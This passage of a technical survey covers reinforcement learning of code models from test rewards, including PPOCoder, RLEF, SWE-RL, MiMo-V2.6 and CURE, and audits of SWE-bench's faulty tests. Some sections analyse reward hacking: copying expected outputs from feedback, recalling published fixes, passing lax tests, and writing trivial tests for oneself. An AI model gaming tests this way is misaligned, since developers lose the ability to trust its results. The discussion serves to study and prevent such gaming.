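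Shojaee and colleagues' PPOCoder kept the four reward values but used PPO and replaced the supervised loss with the KL penalty. It also added points for matching the structure and data flow of a reference solution, so a failing program could still receive some reward. In one experiment, the model had to complete the last 25 tokens of a Python function, and the reward was based on compilation and these matches, without any tests. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52.1% to 97.7%, while the share that matched the original exactly stayed at 42.6%. Exact matching undercounts correct completions, since many differ from the original, but most of the measurable gain was in compilation, which the reward measured directly.

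On APPS, Shojaee and colleagues report scores of 1.74% for PPOCoder and 1.71% for CodeRL. The CodeRL paper gives a higher figure for its own method, so the setups evidently differ. PPOCoder had a larger lead on MBPP, a set of short Python problems that neither model had been trained on, solving 68.2% of them within 80 attempts against CodeRL's 63.0%. Shojaee and colleagues credit the switch to PPO and the KL penalty, which they think causes less memorising of the training problems than a supervised loss does.

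Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, made the feedback more specific. CodeRL trained on programs collected in advance, whereas RLTF generates new ones from the current model during training. When Python reports an error on a particular line, such as an index out of range, RLTF applies an extra penalty of −0.3 to that line alone. For a timeout or endless recursion, the penalty covers the whole program, since no single line is clearly at fault. Another part of the reward rises with the share of tests passed:

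R = −0.3 + 1.3 × (tests passed / all tests)

In *StepCoder*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) returned to the four graded values and changed how the model practises. They thought a long program with many conditions was too hard to get right by chance, so the model starts with most of a reference solution and writes only the end. Once it succeeds often enough, the starting point moves back to an earlier conditional statement, and this repeats until the model writes the whole program.

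They also leave out of the update any code that did not run during the tests, because it cannot have affected the reward. In one of their examples, a test input ran only 75% of the code. In a safe archive function, none of the three tests would run the line that refuses a hostile file. Masking would keep that line from being penalized when another part of the program failed, but would also keep it from being reinforced when the program passed.

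Dou and colleagues compared the methods on one DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters. They used APPS+, their own cleaned version of APPS, in which they had removed or corrected problems with faulty tests and solutions. The figures are pass@1:

| Training | All problems | Competition level |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, no further training | 29.2% | 3.6% |
| Supervised training on APPS+ | 29.8% | 6.4% |
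| Plain PPO | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| PPOCoder | 32.1% | 6.4% |
| RLTF | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| StepCoder | 36.1% | 8.6% |

More elaborate rewards added at most one point to plain PPO's score, while StepCoder added 4.4 points without changing the reward values. StepCoder scored 34.6% without the gradual start and 35.5% without the masking, so the gradual start seems to matter more. The competition-level scores are all multiples of about 0.7 points, which suggests that each problem is worth about 0.7 points and that StepCoder solved about five more competition-level problems than plain PPO.

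Kumar and colleagues later ran RLTF on the same DeepSeek model. It scored about the same as plain PPO on HumanEval (77.9% against 78.0%) and slightly worse on MBPP. On this evidence, finer reward values help little if at all. Later work such as RLEF has extended test rewards to programs that the model revises over several turns.

### Which lines earned the reward

The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of tracing a reward back to the decisions that produced it. Masking unexecuted code helps only when part of the program doesn't run. When a capable model's program fails, it usually runs from start to finish but contains one wrong condition, and GRPO then penalises the correct lines as much as the wrong one.

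Jiang and colleagues address the problem indirectly, by training the model to predict what programs do. They found that ordinary GRPO training improved a model's predictions of variables' final values by only about 4%. Their method, CodeRL+, keeps the all-or-nothing reward for writing programs and uses the failed programs for a second exercise. The model reads a failed program and an input, then predicts the final value of each variable. Its reward is the share of values it gets right. These exercises make up 40% of each batch once enough failures have accumulated.

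For example, if `second_largest` lacks the condition `n < best` and runs on the list 5, 5, 3, it ends with `best` at 5, `second` at 5 and `n` at 3. A model might answer 3 for `second`, as if the function worked, and would get a reward of 0.67. The sandbox can record the right answers when it runs the failed program, so the exercise needs no extra data.

The Qwen model's scores changed as follows:

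| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with CodeRL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| LeetCode problems | 50.6% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.3% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| Predicting a program's output | 60.8% | 66.0% | 85.0% |

The large gain in the last row is unsurprising because the added exercise closely resembles that benchmark. The gains in writing code are smaller, between 1.5 and 3.7 points over GRPO. They were larger for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose average over the three code-writing benchmarks stayed at 30.9% with GRPO and reached 42.1% with CodeRL+. Part of that difference arises because GRPO lowered its HumanEval score by nine points. Jiang and colleagues also tried exercises built from random rollouts, from programs prepared before training, and from inputs and outputs alone. All three gave worse results than exercises built from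 final variable values in the model's own recent failures.

Kumar and colleagues try to find the faulty line. Their method, execution-grounded credit assignment, applies to programs that run and resemble a reference solution in structure but fail a test. It runs both programs on the first input that the model's program gets wrong and records the variables at matching points, about 12 per program. A separate language model, called the debugger, uses the two records to locate the earliest point where the programs diverge. The method then assigns the whole advantage to the tokens at that point.

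In their example, the task is to find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. The model's program compares numbers with `>=` where it should use `>`, so for the list 1, 3, 3, 5 it returns 4 instead of 3. It first diverges from a correct program when it compares the 3s, which points to the line with the comparison. If the program has 200 tokens, 10 of them on that line, and the advantage is −0.25, spreading the advantage evenly gives each token −0.00125. Concentrating it on that line gives each of the ten tokens −0.025, twenty times as much.

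This raised the DeepSeek model's HumanEval score to 82.1%, compared with 79.0% for GRPO and 81.6% for CodeRL+. On MBPP it scored 68.9%, while both other methods scored 67.4%. Training took 18% longer than with GRPO. To test whether the location mattered, Kumar and colleagues put the advantage on a random executed part of the program, which gave 79.6% on HumanEval, and on the last divergence, which gave 80.2%. Finding the right place therefore accounts for most of the gain over GRPO, although the difference between 79.6% and 82.1% is only about four HumanEval problems.

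The result depends on a capable debugger. With a 1.5-billion-parameter debugger, the trained model scored 78.9%, no better than with ordinary GRPO. Kumar and colleagues argue that the model is not simply absorbing the debugger's skill, because this score is still 8.2 points above what the debugger scores when it writes code itself. That is weak evidence, since the model had scored 78.6% before any of this training. The results with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a far stronger model, support the claim better. Using it as the debugger raised the HumanEval score only to 83.7% and gave a lower MBPP score than using the 7-billion-parameter debugger.

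Taken literally, the formula would also make a program's first mistake more likely whenever the program scores above its group's average. The reward is the share of tests passed, so a program that passes 80% of them in a group averaging 40% has a positive advantage, and the formula would assign all of it to the place where the program first went wrong. Using the method only for negative advantages would avoid this.

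Both methods work from programs that fail their tests. The unsafe archive function passes its tests, so CodeRL+ would not turn it into an exercise, and Kumar and colleagues' software would give every line an equal positive advantage.

### New ability or greater reliability

A higher pass@1 can mean that the model solves problems it could not solve before, or that it solves the same problems more reliably. Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and never solves problem B. Training that only improved reliability would raise A's success rate to 100% and leave B's at zero. Pass@1 over the two problems would rise from 25% to 50%, while pass@100 would stay at 50%. If the model gained the ability to solve B, pass@100 would rise too.

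In theory, an all-or-nothing reward should mostly make a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve, rather than teach it to solve new ones. If no rollout solves a problem, every advantage for that problem is zero, so any progress on it has to come from what the model learns on other problems. Reliability alone could still be very useful, since Codex's pass@1 on HumanEval was far below its pass@100. Reliability and new ability are also hard to tell apart in practice, because few users would notice that a model could already solve a problem once in a thousand attempts.

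*CodeRL* provides some evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability. On the hardest APPS problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the model without it by a margin that grew as the number of attempts rose from 1 to 200. The margin also grew with GPT-J, a larger model, and without the program-repair procedure. If training had only made existing solutions more reliable, the margin should have shrunk. However, these models solved well under 1% of such problems on the first attempt, so the result may not hold for models that start out much stronger.

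The newer comparisons by Jiang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues report only pass@1, so their results fit either explanation. Jiang and colleagues also fitted a linear formula that estimates the values of variables from the model's internal activations. The estimates were more accurate after CodeRL+ than after GRPO or before training. This suggests that the model came to represent more of what its programs do, but the gain came from adding the prediction exercise, so it is weak evidence about test rewards alone. Until someone also reports pass@k at large k for current models trained only on test rewards, it is safer to interpret their higher pass@1 as greater reliability.

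## Training over many turns and in whole repositories

Most of the methods described so far use test results only to compute a number that adjusts the model's parameters. The model gets one attempt and never reads the error message. A coding agent runs its code, reads any errors and tries again. To train a model for this kind of work, developers include the feedback in the rollout, which becomes a sequence of turns. Each turn consists of one output from the model and what it gets back, such as a failed test or the contents of a file.

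### Three attempts at a contest problem

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models this way on CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems. RLEF stands for reinforcement learning from execution feedback. Each problem has public tests, whose results the model sees, and private tests, which it never sees. A rollout has five steps:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a program.
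2. The software runs the program on the public tests.
3. If a test fails, the software adds a message with the input, the expected output and the program's output, or a note that the program crashed, ran out of memory or took too long. The model then tries again.
4. The rollout ends when a program passes every public test, or after the third attempt.
5. The software runs the last program on the private tests too. The reward is 1 if it passes everything and −1 if it fails anything. Each response without valid code costs a further 0.2.

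The private tests are needed because the feedback message contains the expected output. If the reward depended on the public tests alone, the model could copy that output into its next program.

One of the paper's examples asks for the largest remainder when dividing one whole number by another, with both between two given limits. For the limits 8 and 26 the answer is 12, but the model's first program printed 13. After reading feedback on this error, the model wrote a program that tried every possible divisor, which was too slow for a range of almost a billion numbers. After a second feedback message, it wrote a program that calculated the best divisor directly and passed all the tests.

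Gehring and colleagues used PPO with a critic that makes one prediction per response, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. Ignoring the KL penalty, if the critic predicted 0 before the first response, the program that printed 13 would get an advantage of +1 because the rollout ended in success. Reinforcing the failed attempt is partly reasonable, since it produced the message that helped the model, but it also reinforces a wrong formula.

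The table gives the share of the 165 test problems that each model solved. In the middle column, the model makes three separate attempts without seeing any feedback.

| Model and training | Three independent attempts | Up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| the same, trained on single attempts | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| the same, trained with RLEF | 9.5% | 16.0% |
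| 70 billion parameters, before training | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| the same, trained on single attempts | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| the same, trained with RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, feedback helped little or not at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o also did slightly worse with feedback (24.3%) than with independent attempts (25.3%). After RLEF, feedback added 6.5 points for the small model and 9.8 for the large one. The paper's text twice gives 38.0% for the large model instead of 40.1%, which would still be a gain of over ten points.

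Test-filtered fine-tuning did not produce the same skill. Gehring and colleagues collected 313,639 successful rollouts from the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned both models on the final programs. The fine-tuned models scored 10.0% and 27.2% on the test problems, slightly below their starting scores.

### Whether the model uses the feedback

A model may score higher after three turns because it uses the feedback, or only because it has learned to write three different programs, which makes it more likely that one works. To distinguish these explanations, Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with messages from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer programs, and their pass@1 fell further behind the results with real feedback as the number of allowed turns grew. Pass@10 fell only slightly, so variety explains some of the gain. Before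 training, the models had often returned the same program even when the feedback identified the error.

In a second check, they withheld the public test results during training and just asked the small model to try again. It reached 10.9%, compared with 16.0% for normal RLEF.

Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning seems to be in reliability rather than new ability. When the large model could produce 100 programs per problem and submit ten, RLEF raised its score from 50.3% to 54.5%, a third of the gain it made with three attempts.

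### How developers build a repository task

Contest problems need one self-contained program. Most software work happens in a repository, which is a project's full set of files together with its history. Users report bugs in *issues*, and programmers propose changes in *pull requests*, which the project's maintainers can merge. *SWE-bench* (2023) turned these records into tasks for testing models, and developers have since used the same recipe for training. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes the steps behind SWE-bench Verified, the version that human programmers checked:

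1. Collect pull requests from open-source Python projects.
2. Keep those that maintainers merged, that resolved an issue and that changed at least one test file.
3. Run the tests on a snapshot from before the change and again after it. Keep the task only if at least one test goes from failing to passing, and drop it if the project does not install or run properly.
4. Have programmers remove tasks with vague issues or overly strict tests.

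Before the human check, SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks, selected from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the pull request, but not the human patch or the tests that came with it.

*Fail-to-pass* tests fail before the human patch and pass after it, so they check that the model fixed the problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before the change and must still pass afterwards, so they check that the model broke nothing else. A solution counts only if it passes both kinds (*UTBoost*, 2025).

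Suppose an early version of the archive function lacked the line that creates missing parent folders, and a user reported that archives with subfolders crash. The human fix added the line and test 2. In the resulting task, test 2 is fail-to-pass, and tests 1 and 3 are pass-to-pass. A model that adds the line gets the full reward even though the path traversal remains. If a user had reported the path traversal instead, the fix would presumably have included a test with a crafted archive, and the reward would depend on the path check. Repository tasks can reward security, but mainly where a programmer once fixed a flaw and wrote a test for it.

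Getting old software to run is a large part of the work. *SWT-Bench* (2024) found that the human patch did not pass reliably for 311 of the SWE-bench tasks, because of randomly failing tests, faulty test set-ups and time limits. *SWE-Factory* (2025) used language models to build the environments. Depending on the model, this produced valid tasks for 34% to 40% of 671 issues, at 2.4 to 4.5 cents per task.

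*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) instead adds a bug to a working repository and keeps the result if a test that used to pass now fails. A model then writes the issue from the code change, the failing test and its output. This method needs no matching issue or pull request, but the project must already have a test that detects the bug.

### Running the tests or comparing patches

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided the environments altogether. They gathered about 11 million pull requests from GitHub and selected bug fixes with a linked issue. The model sees the issue and the full contents of the relevant files, reasons about the problem and writes its edits. The reward is −1 if the edits have the wrong format. Otherwise it is the similarity between the model's patch and the human one, from 0 to 1. The measure comes from Python's standard library:

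similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

Suppose the human patch contains the condition `n < best`, as in `second_largest` from earlier. The model could write `n <= best`, which is wrong, or `best > n`, which is equivalent to the human version. If only the conditions are compared, the wrong one scores 0.94 and the equivalent one scores 0.50. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage the model from exploring solutions that work equally well.

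Even so, training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on this reward raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems it fixed from 5.4% to 34.8%, given the right files and one attempt. Much of the difference is explained by formatting, since the original model wrote only 12.2% of its edits in the required format. A supervised model trained on data from the same pull requests did not have this formatting problem and fixed 29.6%, which is 5.2 points, or 26 of the 500 problems, below the model trained with reinforcement learning.

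The paper's main result of 41.0% comes from a procedure that uses more compute. The model wrote 500 patches per problem, and the software chose one using tests the model had also written. With 20 patches, the score was 33.6%.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding only exact matches with the human patch. The average reward stayed close to zero throughout training because programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. Partial credit for similar text let the model learn from patches that didn't match exactly.

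Masud and colleagues also prefer running the code for repository tasks, although they note that the tests there take a lot of resources. The example with `<=` supports their preference. Similarity to a human patch takes fewer resources to measure, and it can also reflect parts of the patch that no test checks. For example, if the human patch includes a path check, a model that leaves it out scores slightly lower on similarity, but its test results may not change.

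### A large training run in 2026

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the training of two models, Pro and Flash, in unusual detail. Xiaomi reports that agentic and competitive coding make up 68% of the reinforcement learning tasks, and the rest cover visual design, general tool use, cybersecurity and following long contexts.

Some of the coding tasks are repository tasks built from pull requests. Where the original issue was missing or incomplete, a model wrote one from the human patch and was told not to give away the solution. Other tasks came from requests by Xiaomi's employees, from detailed specifications and from functions in existing code. For tasks with a reference patch, Xiaomi ran the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests eight times and required the same outcomes each time. It also audited the tests for errors, used models to grade solutions that passed, and blocked access to published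 fixes.

Each training step uses GRPO on 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 25,088 rollouts, compared with 1,024 in the competition project described earlier. Rollouts average roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, so one step processes about three billion tokens. The software drops groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails.

Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. During this training, Pro's score on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and Flash's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. These gains come from the whole recipe, including the graders and the other tasks, so they do not show the effect of test rewards alone.

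### Training in several harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs its commands. One harness might let the model replace a block of text in a file, while another offers only a command line. When Xiaomi tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in seven harnesses, its score on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 36.4% to 60.6%. A model trained in only one harness may learn habits that don't work in others.

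Xiaomi therefore trained in several small harnesses, each a simple loop with its own instructions, tools and way of managing a long conversation. It avoided commercial harnesses because their parts are hard to vary separately. They also give the model many extra instructions that the reward does not check, so the model could learn to ignore them.

In a dedicated run, Xiaomi trained the model in four of these small harnesses and tested it in Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent, which were not used in training. Mean pass@1 on DeepSWE v1.1 in those three rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap to the training harnesses narrowed, which suggests that much of the skill carries over. But Xiaomi compared the model only with its own earlier versions, not with a model trained in a single harness, so it is unclear how much the variety helped.

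The company repeated the experiment with an open model of nine billion parameters, after first fine-tuning it on examples from MiMo. Averaging its published scores by type of harness gives these gains from reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Gain in the four training harnesses | Gain in the three unseen harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.1 points | 2.5 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
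| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 7.4 points | 3.9 points |

The model improved in every harness on every benchmark. On two of the three benchmarks, however, the gain in unseen harnesses was only slightly more than half the gain in the harnesses used for training, so part of what the model learned was specific to those harnesses.

### One reward for a long rollout

In contest training, a single reward covers a program of perhaps a few hundred tokens. Software agents routinely take 50 to 100 turns or more and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). With plain GRPO, every token the model wrote in such a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent finds the right file in turn 5, breaks a working function in turn 30 and fails, training discourages both actions equally. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *TRACE* for agents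 that search for information. Their method scores individual turns and sped up learning on search tasks, but they did not test it on code.

If the model calls a tool that does not exist or garbles its arguments, Xiaomi's software leaves those tokens out of the update when the rollout succeeds and penalises them more heavily when the rollout fails. This addresses invalid tool calls, but not bad decisions that the model carries out in the correct format.

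Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, use the tests to measure progress along the way. After each edit, their software calculates a score:

progress = p − 0.1 (if any pass-to-pass test now fails) − 0.5 × b

Here p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and b is the share of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. The formula includes the fixed deduction of 0.1 because a task often has ten or a hundred times as many pass-to-pass tests as fail-to-pass tests, so one broken test would hardly change b.

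Suppose a task has two fail-to-pass tests and 100 pass-to-pass tests. The first edit fixes one of the two failing tests, so progress rises from 0 to 0.5. The second edit fixes the other but breaks two old tests, so progress is 1 − 0.1 − 0.01, or 0.89. The third edit repairs those two and brings progress to 1. The gains are therefore 0.5, 0.39 and 0.11. The method multiplies them by 0.2 and adds the results to the ordinary advantage of each step. Earlier steps also get a small share of later gains, and the agent gets a little credit for opening the files that the human patch changed. The agent gains nothing by breaking something on purpose and then repairing it, because the repair only restores the progress it lost.

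Cui and colleagues report substantial improvements in both fixing issues and writing whole repositories from scratch. But the intermediate scores have the same gaps as the final tests. The agent would earn no points for adding a correct path check to `unpack`, because no test result would change, but it would immediately lose points for adding a check that wrongly rejects subfolders.

### Slow and uneven rollouts

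Tests for a contest problem usually finish in seconds, while a repository may have thousands of tests and need a sandbox with all its dependencies. Scoring every edit takes even longer. Cui and colleagues reduce the wait by repeating the agent's edits in a second sandbox and running the tests there while the model writes its next turn. This added only about two seconds on average over 9,600 rollouts.

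Generating rollouts also takes a lot of compute. Gehring and colleagues used 2,304 GPUs for about 20 hours to train the 70-billion-parameter model, with more than half of the GPUs used only to generate programs. Rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost of reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, parameter updates for 43.5% and graders for 12.7%.

Training is also harder because rollouts differ in length. Xiaomi found that average rollout duration varied by a factor of 66 across 25 task sources. If training waits for the slowest rollout, processors sit idle, but if it uses whichever rollouts finish first, short ones are overrepresented. Xiaomi starts extra rollouts for the slow sources, and when a batch is full, it interrupts the unfinished rollouts and resumes them after the update. A long rollout can then contain text from several versions of the policy, which makes its advantage a less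 exact guide for updating the current version.

Long rollouts are also more likely to break for reasons unrelated to the model. If a sandbox crashes in turn 80, a naive reward would count this as the model's failure. Xiaomi uses automatic rules to detect such cases and exclude them from the update.

### Growing length

Because a test reward does not depend on how many turns the agent took, training can make rollouts longer and longer. In Xiaomi's coding-only run with Flash, turns and tokens grew quickly, more rollouts hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. When a model also graded the quality of passing solutions, the number of turns stayed roughly stable and the pass rate kept rising. Some growth may be useful, since benchmark scores and token counts generally rose together in the main runs.

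The main runs also penalized length, but only for successful rollouts on problems that the model solved often enough. This left the model free to explore on harder problems. The penalty increased, up to a maximum, the further a rollout exceeded a reference length taken from the successful rollouts on the same problem.

A penalty like this could also discourage careful work that the tests do not measure. Suppose two agents fix the crash with subfolders, and one of them then tries a crafted archive, finds the path traversal and adds a check. Both pass the same tests, but the agent that added the check used more tokens and may get the lower reward.

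## Where the tests come from and what faulty tests teach

Contest organisers write the tests for contest problems, and programmers write those for repository tasks, usually to check one particular change. Developers also use models to write tests when they need more than people have written. Any of these tests can accept wrong code (a *false pass*) or reject correct code (a *false fail*). *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) warns that poorly constructed unit tests lead to both.

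The version of `unpack` that cuts off every file after the first megabyte is a false pass. The unsafe version is too, if we read "into the given folder" as a requirement. A test that requires an error message not specified in the request causes false fails.

### What each error does to training

Wrong code that passes the tests earns the same reward as correct code, so training reinforces both. This matters more when the model rarely writes correct code. Suppose the tests accept all correct code and 5% of wrong code. If 10% of attempts are correct, then 1,000 attempts include 100 correct programs, which all pass, and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 pass. Correct programs make up 100 of the 145 rewarded attempts, or 69%. If only 1% of attempts are correct, 10 correct programs pass along with about 50 wrong ones, and the share falls to 17%.

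In general, let p be the share of attempts that are correct, t the share of correct code that the tests accept, and f the share of wrong code that they accept. Then:

share of rewarded attempts that are correct = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

False fails lower this share too, because they remove correct programs from the rewarded group. With f at 5%, the formula gives:

| Attempts that are correct | Tests accept all correct code | Tests accept half of it |
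|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 91% |
| 10% | 69% | 53% |
| 1% | 17% | 9% |

The same tests are thus much less trustworthy on problems that the model finds hard.

Training also raises the share of wrong attempts that pass above 5%, because it reinforces whatever passes. For a single problem under the objective described earlier, an all-or-nothing reward with a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the objective multiplies the probability of every passing program, correct or not, by the same factor relative to the failing ones. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct at the start and the factor is 50. The pass rate then rises from 6% to 76%, but only 13% of attempts are correct. The share of wrong attempts that pass rises from 5% to 72%.

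Real training covers thousands of problems at once, which may reduce the harm from faulty tests. Skills that produce correct programs carry over from one problem to the next, while many incorrect programs pass only because of a quirk in one test. But some bad habits carry over just as well, such as leaving out a check that tests rarely cover. The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that training always widens the gap between what the tests measure and what people want, so developers have to keep improving the tests as the model improves.

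A false fail pushes the model away from correct code. In GRPO, a correct program that fails while others in its group pass gets a negative advantage. If the tests reject every correct program, all the rewards are usually zero and the group only wastes computing time. Tests that reject only some correct programs do more damage. For example, if they accept only solutions that use a certain function name, training rewards the model for guessing the name.

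### Audits of the benchmarks

HumanEval's tests were not thorough enough. In 2023, the EvalPlus project generated extra tests to create HumanEval+, and many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

False fails are a bigger problem in repository tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. They found serious flaws in the tests or problem description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

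One problem asks the model to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The human fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A solution that does the same work under another name therefore fails before any test runs. Another problem comes from a pull request that fixed three issues. The problem description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

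The 59.4% covers only 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. Unfair tests are one reason for a model to fail, so this selection favours flawed problems. If none of the other 362 problems were flawed, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. The selection also favours false fails over false passes, since a problem whose tests accept wrong code tends to look solved and would have been left out. Even so, 82 flawed problems is a lot for a set in which three experts had already checked each problem.

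GPT-5.2 still solved 31 unfair problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had added it. In training, the tests for a task like this would reward remembering the published fix.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents and a human researcher then judged 200 of the flagged tasks (27% of all public tasks) to be broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 (34%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about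 30% of the public tasks are broken. Both counts could be too low, because the deeper reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

This audit also looked for false passes. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents did so in only 4.1%, the largest gap of any category. A missing test is probably harder to notice than an unfair one, because it produces no failed solution to investigate.

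The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, but only 66% to 73% of the tasks were not labelled "broken", so the models must have passed some broken ones through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separately audited the whole benchmark and put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This figure covers ambiguous tasks and narrow tests, so it is roughly compatible with OpenAI's.

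### Checking tasks before training on them

Developers build training tasks from pull requests in much the same way, so the tasks probably have similar faults. The Qwen Team's pipeline includes the fail-to-pass check, in which tests must fail before the human fix and pass after it. This shows that the tests detect the fix, but not that they match the request. *The Verification Horizon* describes tasks that refer to private chat discussions, and tests that expect a spelling mistake from the original code.

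To find such tasks, the Qwen Team built a judge, an agent that explores the repository, runs commands and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Given examples and the human patch, the judge achieved F1 scores of 91% on the first question and 81% on the second against human labels. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The second question is harder because the judge has to work out from the source code what the tests cover.

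Faulty tasks were much more common among those a Qwen model never solved than among those it often solved. A developer who keeps the hardest tasks, hoping they teach the most, therefore also collects bad tests. Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same. The gain on SWE-bench Pro is hard to interpret because many of its tasks are broken.

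Xiaomi checks its tests for both stability and accuracy. The eight runs mentioned earlier are meant to catch tests that give different results on the same code. A test that fails at random 30% of the time has a 6% chance of passing all eight runs. One that fails 2% of the time has an 85% chance, so it would probably stay in the training set and reject one correct solution in 50.

To check the tests' accuracy, Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each task four times. An auditing agent gets the problem statement, the tests, the human patch, and the four solutions with their test results and full logs. It first writes down what a correct solution requires and whether the tests check for this. Then it judges each solution and compares its verdict with the reward. A solution that passed but looks wrong suggests a false pass, and one that failed but looks right suggests a false fail or a problem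 with running the tests. Xiaomi reviews the disagreements and rewrites or removes tests that impose requirements not stated in the task.

Looking at real attempts can reveal faults that nobody would notice by reading the tests, but four attempts are a small sample. If one attempt in 20 is a false pass, four attempts will include at least one only 19% of the time, while a training group of 16 rollouts will include at least one 56% of the time. The auditing agent is also a language model and may overlook the same requirement as the agent it audits.

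### Training a model to write tests

More tests would reduce false passes, and models can write them with little effort. But a model can make the same mistake in its program and in its test, as in the earlier example of counting "aba" in "abababa". Three projects try to make generated tests more reliable.

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduce CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. The model writes 16 of each per problem. CURE needs no reference solutions, but each training problem comes with some tests. A program's reward is the number of these supplied tests it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes them all.

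The reward for a generated test depends on which programs it accepts. If it accepts every correct program, its reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects. If it rejects even one correct program, it loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. Suppose six of the 16 programs are correct:

| Generated test | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and demanding | 6 of 6 | 3 of 10 | +7 |
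| Right but easy | 6 of 6 | 9 of 10 | +1 |
| Accepts everything | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Expects a wrong answer that four programs share | 0 of 6 | 4 of 10 | −4 |

A simpler reward, 1 for accepting all the correct programs and 0 otherwise, would give the test that accepts everything full marks.

Wang and colleagues derive their reward from the question of when generated tests can pick out the better of two programs. Let u be the share of generated tests that are right, b the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and c the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. With enough tests, the correct program almost certainly passes more of them than the wrong one, provided that this quantity is positive:

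μ = u·(1 − b) − (1 − u)·c

The value c measures how often the coder and tester agree on a wrong answer. With u at 0.8, b at 0.4 and c at 0.1, μ is 0.46, and more tests help. If the model usually misreads a request in the same way, u might be 0.2 and c 0.9. Then μ is −0.60, and more tests make the wrong program more likely to win. Training with the CURE reward gave an average c of 9.1%, against 14.7% with the simpler reward, but that average may still include requests like this one.

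CURE raised the accuracy of generated tests by an average of 37.8 points for two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The share of problems the models solved at the first attempt rose by 5.3 points, and the gain was 9.0 points when the generated tests were used to select one of 16 programs. On Codeforces contest problems, the larger model's test accuracy rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, while the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose only from 7.3% to 12.1%. Evidently a model can learn to write correct tests for many problems it cannot solve.

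In another run, the reward for training the 14-billion-parameter model came only from generated tests, and the model improved about as much as it did with the problems' own tests. A CURE-trained model with four billion parameters, which reasons at length before answering, wrote the generated tests. Even before CURE training, this smaller model solved 72.5% of the problems on one benchmark, compared with 36.4% for the larger one. Its training to write tests had also used the problems' own tests. The result therefore does not show that a model can be trained safely on its own tests from the start.

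CURE also inherits false passes from the problems' own tests. The unsafe `unpack` passes all three of its tests, so CURE would count it as correct. If the model then wrote a test with a crafted archive, that test would reject a program counted as correct. The test's reward could be at most zero, so training would discourage the one test that finds the flaw.

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use two separate models, a coder and a tester. The tester reads the coder's program before writing tests, so it can target likely weak points. They argue that a single model should not test its own program this way, because it could write trivial tests and gain more as a coder than it lost as a tester.

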